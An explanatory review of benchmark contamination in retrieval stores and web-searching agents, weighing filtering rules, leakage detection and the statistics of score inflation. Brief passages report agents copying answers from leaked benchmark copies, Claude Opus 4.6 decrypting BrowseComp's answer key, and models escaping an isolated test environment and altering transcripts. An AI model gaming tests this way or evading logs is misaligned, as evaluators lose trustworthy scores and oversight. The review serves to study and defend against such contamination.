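Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a public store of 1.4 trillion tokens cut into passages of up to 256 words. They searched the unfiltered store once, kept the 1,000 nearest passages for each test query and filtered only those, because cleaning and re-indexing the whole store for every filter would have taken too much compute. The language model then read the three best remaining passages.

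Filtering the candidates after retrieval gives the same results as cleaning the whole store first. A passage's rank score depends only on the passage and the query, so deleting one passage doesn't change the order of the others. If at least three of the 1,000 candidates remain, the first three are the ones a cleaned store would have returned. This is guaranteed only for an exact search, which Shao and colleagues used. Faster approximate searches miss some passages, and an index rebuilt after cleaning may miss different ones.

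The shortcut filters the results of a test run but doesn't change the store. The team published the raw passages and the index, so anyone who uses them to evaluate a system has to filter the results again.

For language modelling, the team had models predict 512 tokens at a time. The standard filter, like RETRO's, removed passages with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 to those tokens. It also removed passages that shared a run of 32 tokens with them (one part of the appendix gives 13), and the team found this second rule critical for removing near-identical passages. They also tried no filter, and an aggressive filter that removed any passage sharing a run of eight words.

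Retrieval helped less with language modelling as the filter got stricter, but it still helped somewhat even under the eight-word rule. With the standard filter, the full store lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on general web text from 4.09 to 3.50. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, it raised accuracy from 26.6% to 34.6%, and the choice of filter hardly mattered. Shao and colleagues think this is probably because the store contained fewer copies of Natural Questions.

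The score may have stayed the same partly because the standard filter can't detect these questions. For question answering, it used only the 13-gram Jaccard rule. "Who developed the concept of total quality management?" has eight words, so it contains no 13-gram. The paper's appendix prints a dozen of the questions, and none is longer than ten words. The eight-word rule could catch a verbatim copy of some of these questions, provided it compares passages with the question and not just the short answer. The flat result under that rule is therefore somewhat better evidence, but the rule would still miss a reworded copy.

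### Whole passages and short questions

A filter can also miss copies of longer questions, because Jaccard similarity falls as the text around a copy grows. The result depends on whether the filter compares a test item with a document, a passage or a paragraph. RETRO's filter used whole documents, and the MassiveDS filter used passages of up to 256 words.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words from twelve sources chosen for quality and variety. They removed every paragraph with a 13-gram Jaccard similarity above 0.7 to any test query. When they compared CompactDS with Google Search, they applied a stricter rule to the search results and removed any paragraph that shared even one 13-gram with the query.

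The table shows when each rule would catch a verbatim copy of a question inside a longer text, assuming that no 13-gram occurs twice:

| Rule | Copy of a 40-word question | Copy of an 8-word question |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram Jaccard of 0.8 or more (MassiveDS, standard) | Only if the whole text has at most 47 words | Never |
| 13-gram Jaccard above 0.7 (CompactDS) | Only if the whole text has at most 51 words | Never |
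| Any shared 13-gram (Google Search results) | Always | Never |
| Any shared run of 8 words (MassiveDS, aggressive) | Always | Always |

Using paragraphs helps because many web pages put a question in its own paragraph. But the 0.7 rule leaves room for only 11 other words, so the most damaging copies, those with the answer or a short explanation in the same paragraph, would often stay in the store.

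Lyu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after cleaning, combining the results from eight stores that each drew on one source. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU, on MMLU Pro (a harder version with ten options per question) and on AGI Eval, a set of questions from exams such as the SAT. It rose slightly on GPQA and considerably on MATH. The team suspects that duplicated runs of words interfere with the step-by-step reasoning those two tests require. The rise means that the difference between the two scores doesn't measure leakage alone, because cleaning also changes which other passages the model reads.

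The stricter rule for Google Search had a larger effect. All the scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| | MMLU | MMLU Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 68.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Google Search, before cleaning | 73.1 | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| Google Search, after cleaning | 70.5 | 42.8 | 31.9 |
| CompactDS, cleaned with the 0.7 rule | 75.3 | 53.1 | 32.4 |

Cleaning removed more than half of the gain from search on MMLU (2.6 of 4.2 points) and MMLU Pro (3.6 of 6.6). The difference on GPQA is about six of 448 questions, so it could easily be chance. These figures may overstate the leakage, because the cleaning rule also removes legitimate pages, such as one that quotes the same statute as a law question.

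Lyu and colleagues conclude that CompactDS matches or outperforms Google Search, but they cleaned the two with different rules. On MMLU and MMLU Pro, CompactDS outscores even the uncleaned search results, so the stricter cleaning of Google's results doesn't explain the whole gap. CompactDS may still owe part of its score to copies that the 0.7 rule missed. Rerunning it with the 13-gram rule would test this. The index wouldn't need to be rebuilt, because the rule can be applied to the retrieved passages.

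### Useful documents and reworded answers

Stores of worked solutions are harder to judge because a good store for a mathematics test contains problems much like those in the test. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) filled a store with thinking traces, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes while solving a problem. Their main store has traces for about 59,000 problems, mostly mathematical. They removed samples whose 13-gram Jaccard similarity to a test question exceeded a threshold. This removed about 1.8% of the data.

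They then tested several models on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With chunks of traces from the store, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 80.0%, and GPT-5 solved three more problems, rising from 86.7% to 91.7%.

After a text filter has removed copies of test problems from a retrieval store, a test problem may still have a very high cosine similarity to a document that remains. Similarity alone can't show whether that document is a useful similar problem, which the encoder is meant to find, or a reworded copy of the test problem with its solution, which a 13-gram filter would miss.

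High similarity doesn't guarantee that a passage is useful. When Shao and colleagues searched for the year of the Eagles' last Super Bowl win, the top result was the fragment "Eagles won the Super Bowl," which shares most of its words with the question but doesn't give the year.

Two passages that Lyu and colleagues retrieved from CompactDS are harder to classify:

- A GPQA question asks for a ratio involving hydrogen atoms in the second excited state, a particular energy level, in the atmosphere of the star Sirius. One retrieved passage poses a similar question about the first excited state and solves it. The model still has to put in a different energy, but it no longer has to work out the method.
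- An MMLU Pro question asks which application is unsuitable for hash tables, a way of storing data. One retrieved passage mentions that hash tables are a poor choice for range searches. This gives the answer away, yet it is an ordinary fact about hash tables and the passage needn't have anything to do with the test.

Whether these passages count as leaks depends on what the score is meant to show. Both are fair if it is meant to show how well a system answers questions using a retrieval store. Both weaken a claim that the model can reason its way to an answer, even though neither is a copy of the test item.

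Other evidence can help when similarity is not enough, and for the thinking traces the most convincing evidence is the dates. The AIME problems came out after the collections that Arabzadeh and colleagues used, so the store can't contain copies of the AIME problems, although it may contain older problems with the same solution. This argument doesn't apply to the other two tests, GPQA Diamond and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, which are from 2023 and 2024.

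The team also tested storing the model's final outputs instead of its reasoning traces. If the gains came from copied answers, the outputs should help at least as much as the traces, because they contain the answers too. On AIME, the outputs helped less than the traces for all three models, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 81.7%, below its score without retrieval. But on LiveCodeBench, where each output is a finished program, the outputs raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 45.1% to 56.4%, while the traces raised it only to 48.0%. An auditor looking for reworded test problems in this store should start with the LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved only with the outputs.

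In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) built a store from test items to study how systems cope with errors in stored documents. They had a language model rewrite all 14,042 MMLU test questions as short reference articles that state the correct answer, then used 700 of the original questions as queries. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 42.3% correctly without retrieval and 98.6% with it, a rise of 56.3 points. With every item leaked ($c = 1$), the formula $c(1-a)$ from the section on text matching gives a maximum rise of 57.7 points.

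When the articles contained factual errors, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model mostly repeated the answer in the store, whether or not it was correct.

CompactDS raised MMLU accuracy by only 6.4 points, far less than a full answer key would, but it could still contain some of the answers. If the store held the answers to a fifth of the questions and the model got all of those right, accuracy would rise by $0.2 \times 31.1$, or 6.2 points, nearly the whole gain. Legitimate documents could also account for the entire gain. To distinguish between these explanations, an auditor has to check which questions the model newly got right and what the system retrieved for them.

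An auditor could also use the method of Yang and colleagues as a positive control, by rewriting a few hundred test items as articles, planting them in a copy of the store and counting how many the check finds. A 13-gram filter would probably miss many of the rewritten items.

### Checking a store of labelled examples

Stores of labelled examples, such as the jailbreak codebook of Alanova and colleagues or the Class-RAG library, are usually far smaller than these, so their developers can afford a more careful check:

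1. Fix the versions of the store, the encoder and all the settings, then run the test and record the score.
2. For every test item, retrieve the neighbours that the system would use and a few dozen more. Repeat the search with an independent encoder, and search the text by containment to find copies that both encoders misplace.
3. Read each pair, or have a language model with a measured error rate judge it. Count copies, rewordings and translations as matches. Keep a separate list of entries that share only a template or a technique, for readers who define leakage more broadly.
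4. Delete every match from the store itself, so that it can't come back as a neighbour of some other test item. Retrieve again and judge any entries that have moved up into the results, until a round finds no new matches.
5. Run the test again with nothing else changed. Report both scores, the number of test items that had a match and the number of entries deleted.

The count of affected items matters because two equal scores can mean that the matches did no harm or that the check found none.

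The jailbreak filter's score $s(x)$ is a maximum over the codebook entries, so removing entries during cleaning can only lower the score or leave it the same. At a fixed threshold, the cleaned filter can't block anything that it previously let through, so neither recall nor the number of harmless prompts blocked by mistake can rise. If the developers choose a new threshold after cleaning, they should use validation data to choose it and report the result separately.

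Rerunning the test after cleaning can show that the affected items are harder than the rest. Dropping them, as Oblakov and colleagues did, would hide any such difference. Suppose that 60 of 500 unsafe test prompts have a match in the codebook, and that the filter blocks all 60 and 380 of the other 440. Its recall is 88.0%. Dropping the 60 prompts gives $380/440$, or 86.4%. If the cleaned filter still blocks the same 380 but only 32 of the 60 because they are harder, its recall on the full test is $412/500$, or 82.4%.

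Some of the fall in recall may be unrelated to leakage, because a filter with fewer examples of a type of attack will catch fewer attacks of that type. The developers can estimate this effect in a separate run by deleting the entry nearest to each unaffected test prompt and measuring how far recall on those prompts falls. If it falls much less than it did on the affected prompts, the matches were probably leaking answers as well as serving as ordinary examples.

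Cleaning the store does not change the weights of the encoder or the classifier. If the Class-RAG classifier had trained on test items, for example, deleting them from the library would not undo that training, and the difference between the scores before and after cleaning would measure only the effect of leakage through the library.

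## Observing agents that search the live web

When an agent searches the live web, the whole web is its retrieval store, so evaluators can't remove the pages that contain benchmark items. Instead, they run the benchmark and then read the log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened.

Search-time contamination happens when an agent finds benchmark material on the web during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. In one of their logs, an agent was answering a question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. It worked out a wrong answer, then found a copy of HLE on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and submitted the answer listed there.

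To measure how common this is, the team ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a web address containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. They flagged about 3.4% of questions in HLE, 1.9–4.2% in GPQA and 1% in SimpleQA.

The rule checks only page addresses, so it can't establish whether a page displayed the question the agent was answering. For HLE, it matches the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". More seriously, it misses every copy hosted outside Hugging Face. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, but they could still have found answers elsewhere.

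### Reading the pages as well as the addresses

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also examines what the pages contained. It distinguishes three levels of leakage and detects each one differently.

- Metadata leakage means that a search returns an address pointing to benchmark material, whether or not the agent opens it. The team matched addresses against a list of dataset names, hosting sites such as GitHub, and exam-preparation sites such as Quizlet.
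- Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. The team divided the longest common substring of the page and the question by the length of the question, and treated a high ratio as a sign of leakage.
- Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged this. Its instructions required long verbatim stretches of the question with the answer alongside, and told it to reject similar questions with different details.

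The list for metadata leakage also includes the words "quiz", "question" and "test". If the program accepts these anywhere in an address, an article about blood tests would count as a match. Because the search engine chooses the results, a match is weak evidence of what the agent was trying to do, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent was looking for the benchmark.

The judge for answer leakage is more reliable. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, people confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged. On the first 160 questions of another benchmark, Medbullets, it had 100% precision and 83.3% recall. The recall figure is rough because the judge flagged only ten search steps in all of Medbullets, so the figure must be based on either 6 or 12 true cases. The judge's instructions also exclude reworded copies, which would make its counts too low even with perfect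 recall.

### Six medical benchmarks

Most of the results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose logs include every query, page and reasoning step. The table gives the team's accuracy figures in per cent. The last column combines all questions for which the agent found an explicit answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Search off | Search on | No metadata leakage | Metadata leakage | Answer found: accuracy |
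|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 97.1 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 73.9 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 100 |
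| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 88.9 |

MedMCQA stands out because the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions tested. The questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums copy them freely. The team tested only the longer half of the MedMCQA and MMLU questions, so the rates for these benchmarks may not hold for shorter questions. Newer benchmarks also leaked. One of the addresses flagged for MedXpertQA, released in 2025, leads to a research paper that prints some of its questions.

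After an answer leak, accuracy was 73.9% on MedXpertQA and 88.9% on Medbullets, although both figures come from small groups. The paper's introduction is therefore too strong in saying that accuracy after a leak exceeds 95% whatever the difficulty of the task. An agent that has seen the answer can still get the question wrong, for example because a website lists the options in a different order from the test.

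The team also tested three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu, which searches curated sources, for none. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, Valyu's leakage rate was 65% according to the paper's appendix and 78% according to its main text. Valyu's lack of leakage on MedQA therefore reflects where it searches, and wouldn't carry over to a benchmark built from those sources.

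A high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate a score by much. Gemini Deep Research answered 99 of the 100 MedQA questions correctly with search and 97 without it, so the 60 leaks could have raised its score very little. Training on MedQA, which has been public since 2020, could still have raised its score without search.

### Would the agent have answered correctly anyway?

Wang and colleagues report that search-time contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to come from the 149 HLE questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, and three questions are worth 2.0 percentage points. The rest of the difference would have to come from pages that didn't state the answer, or from chance. The gap between the questions with and without metadata leakage is only about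 1.2 standard errors.

The subtraction assumes, as the team acknowledges, that both groups of questions are equally hard. On other benchmarks it gives results that are hard to believe. The "inflation" is $91.3 - 92.8 = -1.5$ points for MedQA and $-2.9$ points for MedMCQA, which would mean that leakage lowered the score most on the benchmark with by far the most leaked answers.

Selection is a likelier explanation. An agent that already knows an answer can stop early, while a hard question keeps it searching, and every extra search is another chance for a flagged address to appear. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it gets right 85% of the time. Metadata leakage has no effect on the answers, but it occurs on 16% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones:

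| | Easy | Hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata leakage | 76 of 80 correct | 204 of 240 correct | 87.5% |
| No metadata leakage | 399 of 420 correct | 221 of 260 correct | 91.2% |

The leaked questions score almost 4 points lower only because more of them are hard. If leaked pages then led the agent to answer ten more of them correctly, their accuracy would rise to 90.6%. That is still below the accuracy on the other questions, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that leaked pages lower accuracy.

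The MedMCQA results fit this account. The agent scored 61.7% when it found the wording of a question but not its answer, and 84.4% when it saw only metadata. The first group probably consisted of hard questions on which the agent kept searching without success, since reading a question a second time could hardly lower the score by 23 points.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Popular exam questions may be widely copied and also easy for a model trained on them. Comparing leaked with unleaked questions would then exaggerate the effect of the leak.

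Wang and colleagues also followed each question from one search step to the next. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct 7.7% of the time at the step where it found the leaked answer and 89.7% of the time one step later. Comparing a question with itself removes differences in difficulty, but the team counted every step without an answer as wrong. The 7.7% figure is therefore low partly because the agent hadn't answered yet, and it would have got some of those questions right eventually anyway.

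A second analysis uses a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how quickly patients recover or die. Here the event is the first correct answer, and the model estimates the rate $h(t)$ at which it occurs at step $t$:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3} \beta_k x_k(t)\Big)$$

Each $x_k$ switches from 0 to 1 once the corresponding level of leakage has occurred, and $\exp(\beta_k)$ is the factor by which the rate then changes. For explicit answers, the factor ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on the HLE questions. For metadata, it was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, including 0.45 on MMLU. The model does not account for question difficulty, so the 0.45 probably has the same cause as the low scores in the table.

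A better test is to block the leaked pages and rerun the agent on the leaked questions. Leakage inflates overall accuracy by the share of questions that leaked, multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them.

This estimate has the same form as OpenAI's for CLIP, but it compares accuracies on the same questions rather than on two different groups of images, so differences in difficulty don't affect it. For MedMCQA, the share is 0.243 and accuracy with the pages available is 94.9%. If accuracy with the pages blocked fell to 84.7%, the agent's score on the other questions, the inflation would be 2.5 points. If it fell to 72.5%, the agent's overall score without search, the inflation would be 5.4 points. The largest inflation in the study may well be on MedMCQA rather than on HLE.

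Rerunning MedQA with the flagged addresses blocked could also explain the puzzling result on that dataset. If accuracy on the questions with metadata leakage stayed near 88%, those questions were harder. If it rose towards 93%, the flagged pages had been distracting the agent.

The agent may find another copy, so the evaluator would have to check the new logs too and repeat the process until no leaks remain. Running each question several times would average out variation in the agent's searches. Applying the same block to some unleaked questions would show whether it also removed useful pages. These checks need not cost much, since Wang and colleagues spent $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research, and the 507 leaked MedMCQA questions are only 7% of the total.

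Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the flagged questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. On GPQA, the simple comparison had shown no advantage for flagged questions, but the rerun showed that one agent had benefited from the leaks. Only 3.4% of HLE was affected, so a 15-point drop on those questions lowers the overall score by about half a point. That could change the order of two closely ranked models, but it explains very little of the gain from search, which roughly tripled one agent's HLE score.

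### Blocking pages

The simplest remedy is to block known sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, for HLE with web access, the company blocked a published list of sources in both the search tool and the page reader. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer from a page about HLE. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes much the same procedure for HLE, and a separate blocklist for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

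Anthropic's improved transcript check found three cases on HLE that the first version had missed, and the score for Opus 4.6 fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, the new check flagged 11 answers from a set-up in which several copies of the model work together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, so automatically marking flagged answers as wrong can overcorrect by a wide margin. That rule is reasonable for a developer that wants a cautious score, but evaluators should apply the same rule to every model they compare.

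Blocklists are always incomplete. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only slightly and left other possible sources accessible. Longer blocklists also make the test less realistic, because ordinary users don't block sites such as GitHub, which hold plenty of material an agent could legitimately use.

With a date filter, evaluators don't have to list sites. Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages published before each benchmark's release, and scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. The filter may have lowered scores partly by removing leaked copies and partly by removing useful recent pages. It also relies on publication dates, which many pages lack or state wrongly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied such filters in tests where a model "forecasts" past events. They recommend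 stronger safeguards or frozen snapshots of the web with reliable dates.

Log checks can also fail. Claude Opus 4.6 once identified its test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). A program that searches visited pages for the question's wording wouldn't recognise an encrypted file. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a more extreme case from July 2026, in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and investigators found altered transcripts. An evaluator who suspects such behaviour needs network records that the agent can't edit.

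Angulo and colleagues also argue that a benchmark's designers can't certify it as free of search-time contamination, because contamination depends on the agent, its tools and the day of the test. Tongyi Deep Research found answers online to 2.7% of MedQA questions, while Gemini Deep Research found answers to 60 of the first 100. The two checks differed, but a gap that large supports the argument. The evaluator therefore has to report the contamination check with each score.

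### Freezing the web or hiding the questions

Evaluators can replace the live web with a fixed document collection, which they can search and clean. Every agent then searches the same documents, and anyone can repeat the test later. BrowseComp-Plus does this for part of BrowseComp. Each question comes with documents that support the answer, along with irrelevant and misleading ones. However, agents no longer have to deal with a live search engine, broken pages or missing evidence. Answers are also likely to be easier to find in a collection assembled around the test questions than on the open web.

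Private questions keep the test realistic, provided nobody publishes them. HLE and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but other people uploaded open copies. Some of these people removed the canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and exclude a dataset. Research on leakage can also spread the questions. Han and colleagues released their complete logs on Hugging Face, the site they had been monitoring, and they warn that shared logs can leak benchmark data.

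### New questions about recent events

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) addresses a different weakness of browsing tests, that a model may already know the answer. Without any tools, six models answered between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Some of these correct answers may come from training on the questions and some from general knowledge, but blocking web pages can't prevent either.

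The team also used BrowseComp-Plus to test agents when the evidence is missing, by deleting all supporting documents but leaving the search tool working. The average success rate, again over four attempts, was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with search over the stripped collection. They conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm what they already believe. That may be partly right, but the two conditions also had different instructions. The prompt without tools included an instruction to make a best guess, while the default search prompt included instructions to rely on credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that drops an answer because it can't find support is following the search prompt.

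The new benchmark has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on facts from the 90 days before its construction. The team took these facts from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities and left out famous events. Reviewers rejected a question if they could find older evidence for all its recent clues or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

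Without search, no model answered more than 2% of the new questions correctly. With search, eleven models scored 28–43% on them, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as 25–40 points, but its results range from 14 to 36. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, which suggests that the new ones aren't much harder for humans. They could still be harder for agents, for instance if the study's only search service covers obscure new pages poorly. The lower scores are therefore good evidence that BrowseComp scores overstate models' ability, but they don't establish by how much.

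The paper also reports that model rankings changed. BrowseComp's rank correlation was 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. With only eleven models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

New questions protect a benchmark better than a blocklist at first, because no copies of them exist yet. But the LiveBrowseComp team has posted its benchmark on Hugging Face, where agents can find it and developers can collect it for training. Keeping it fresh would mean writing and checking new questions every few months, which the team describes as expensive and hard to scale.

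## When the training data are closed: declarations, hidden tests and statistical detection

Many developers release an encoder without its training data, or offer it only as an online service, so outsiders can't search the data for test items. They can still read what the developer says about the data, test the encoder on items nobody has published, or look for statistical signs that it was trained on a benchmark. All of this evidence is indirect, and some of it shows something other than whether the test items were in the data.

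### What developers declare

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a standard leaderboard for text encoders. It combines many datasets for search, classification, clustering and other tasks, and its maintainers encourage developers to list the datasets their encoders trained on. From these lists they compute a zero-shot score, which Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define as

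$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of those that the encoder trained on. An encoder that trained on one of 20 datasets scores $1 - 1/20$, or 95%. e5-mistral-7b-instruct has this score on MTEB's English benchmark, and Chung and colleagues take its consistently strong results as a sign that it generalises.

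At 95%, training on the benchmark's own data can't have raised the average much. Suppose that training on a dataset's training split adds 10 points to the encoder's result on that dataset and nothing elsewhere. If the encoder was trained on one dataset in 20, its average rises by half a point. If it was trained on ten of the 20, its average rises by five points, which could easily change the order of a leaderboard.

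Chung and colleagues designed the zero-shot score to show whether an encoder trained on data from the same sources as the tests. It does not measure item overlap, and developers typically declare only training splits. For example, a search model trained on MS MARCO and ORCAS would count as zero-shot on Robust04, even though Fröbe and colleagues found near-duplicates of 69% of Robust04's topics in those two datasets.

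The first version of the leaderboard's filter also gave developers a reason not to disclose their training data, because its default view kept models with unknown training data and marked them with a warning sign. The maintainers chose this default in January 2025 while discussing *Zero shot* (2025), by x-tabdeveloping, the code change that introduced the filter. One contributor wanted to remove these models, arguing that showing them would keep rewarding developers who hide their data. Another feared that removing them would leave most of the leaderboards nearly empty, and that users looking for well-known commercial models would switch the filter off or go elsewhere.

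Suppose one developer declares that its encoder was trained on one of 20 benchmark datasets, while another trains an encoder on all 20 and declares nothing. A default filter that shows only models with a score of 100% or unknown training data will hide the first encoder and show the second. The first developer could get its encoder back into the default view by deleting the declaration. Users complained that the rule penalised transparency, and the maintainers replaced it with what Chung and colleagues call a more granular approach, meant to inform users about training data without hiding strong models whose developers disclose it.

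The contributor who objected to the default also suggested that companies could certify which benchmarks they did not train on, without releasing their data. Companies might agree to this more readily than to publishing a full list. But the certification is only as reliable as the company's search of its own data. Oblakov and colleagues screened their training data against Aegis-2.0 and later found that it still contained a fifth of the benchmark's test prompts.

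This system works poorly for datasets without a training split. MTEB's documentation describes a filter that selects models by the tasks on which they are zero-shot. If developers declare only training splits, the formula implies that every encoder will count as zero-shot on a test-only dataset, which has none to declare. The format also lets developers declare test splits, and an example entry in the paper by Chung and colleagues lists the test split of ArguAna, a set of argumentative essays. However, an encoder loses its zero-shot status on a test-only dataset only if its developer volunteers that it was trained on the test data. When the maintainers designed the first filter, one of them noted that it had no place for models trained on test data and that he wasn't sure how to handle them.

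If test-only datasets count as unseen by default, the score can't fall below their share of the benchmark. Suppose 8 of a benchmark's 20 datasets have no training split, and an encoder was trained on the training splits of the other 12. Its score is $1 - 12/20$, or 40%, although it used every training split available. Computing the score over those 12 datasets alone gives 0%, which describes the encoder better. A leaderboard could report the second figure and list the test-only datasets separately as "unknown".

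### Tests that nobody has published

In the same discussion, a member of the Arctic Embed team recommended keeping the evaluation data secret. The team had compared competing encoders on MIRACL, a popular multilingual search benchmark, and on CLEF, a little-known one that those encoders had not been trained on. Several that did well on MIRACL were much less competitive on CLEF. The team was evaluating its competitors, but anyone can repeat this kind of comparison.

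The MTEB maintainers later adopted hidden tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which launched with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones. Anyone can download the public datasets and reproduce the results, but only the maintainers have the private ones and can run those tests. They publish a description, some statistics and a few sample items for each private dataset. According to Hugging Face, a large drop from the public to the private datasets suggests overfitting, and some models already show a notable drop.

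A drop can have causes other than overfitting, because the two groups of datasets differ in language, subject and difficulty. One reader commented below the announcement that English-only encoders tended to do worse on the private datasets, while multilingual ones did better. The languages in the private group could explain that pattern without any overfitting.

Comparing the drop with that of similar encoders shows how much of it is unusual. If an encoder falls from 70 points to 60, and other encoders for the same languages fall by 8 on average, only 2 of the 10 points are left to explain. On a single dataset, even those 2 points may be chance, since RTEB accepts datasets with as few as 50 queries. If the scores for single queries have a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over 50 queries has a standard error of $0.35/\sqrt{50}$, or about 5 points out of 100.

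The absence of a drop does not prove that the training data are clean either, because several private datasets come from public material. The maintainers adapted one from TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial tables and text, and another partly from FiQA, a public finance dataset. A third is a subset of the CoNaLa programming challenge with Japanese questions. They built a code-search dataset from GitHub functions, using each function's written description as the query.

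An encoder may have trained on any of these sources. Keeping the datasets private hides which items the maintainers chose and how they formatted them, but the underlying texts are still public, and the published descriptions name some of the sources. An encoder that trained on TAT-QA and on the public half of RTEB could therefore get inflated scores on both halves and show no drop between them.

Users of a hidden test also have to trust its maintainers, who promise not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test on those datasets only through public channels, so that no company gets an advantage. If an encoder runs only on its provider's servers, the maintainers must send the private texts to the provider, and users have to trust the provider not to train on them. If a developer can submit many versions of an encoder and release the best one, the private datasets gradually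 become validation data.

### Altering the public items

Evaluators can also alter public test items, which requires no secrecy. If an encoder does well because it has memorised a benchmark's wording, its score should fall more than other encoders' scores when the wording changes.

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, alter the items at the time of the test. A language model paraphrases them, changes their style, expands or shortens them, or translates them. Eleven encoders lost an average of 8.4 points on 19 English datasets. Frank and Afli then used MTEB's metadata to separate the cases in which an encoder had trained on the dataset from those in which it had not:

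| Declared status | Encoder–dataset pairs | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dataset | 33 | 8.35 points |
| Zero-shot | 157 | 8.84 points |

The encoders known to have trained on a dataset lost slightly less than the others. This counts against the idea that training on a benchmark's data makes results depend on its exact wording.

It is much weaker evidence about leaked test items. The declarations mostly concern training splits, so the encoders in the upper row may never have been trained on the items that Frank and Afli altered. They probably gained familiarity with the task and the subject from the training split, and most of that should still help after a paraphrase, because the encoder still has to match a scientific claim with the right abstract. For search datasets, only the queries changed, so an encoder that had memorised the documents would have kept that advantage.

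The mix of encoders may also explain the half-point difference. The four multilingual encoders lost 5.0 points on average, so the other seven must have lost about 10.3, largely because translation hurts them more. If the share of multilingual encoders were ten percentage points higher among the 33 pairs than among the 157, that alone would produce a gap of 0.5 points. A better comparison would leave out the translations and compare encoders that trained on a given dataset with encoders that did not. Frank and Afli call their analysis exploratory and note that the metadata can't rule out undeclared training.

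### Statistical signs of training

Language models assign a probability to every token of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text from their training data. This signal is usually too weak to use on a single item, since some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them. Auditors therefore combine the evidence from a whole dataset.

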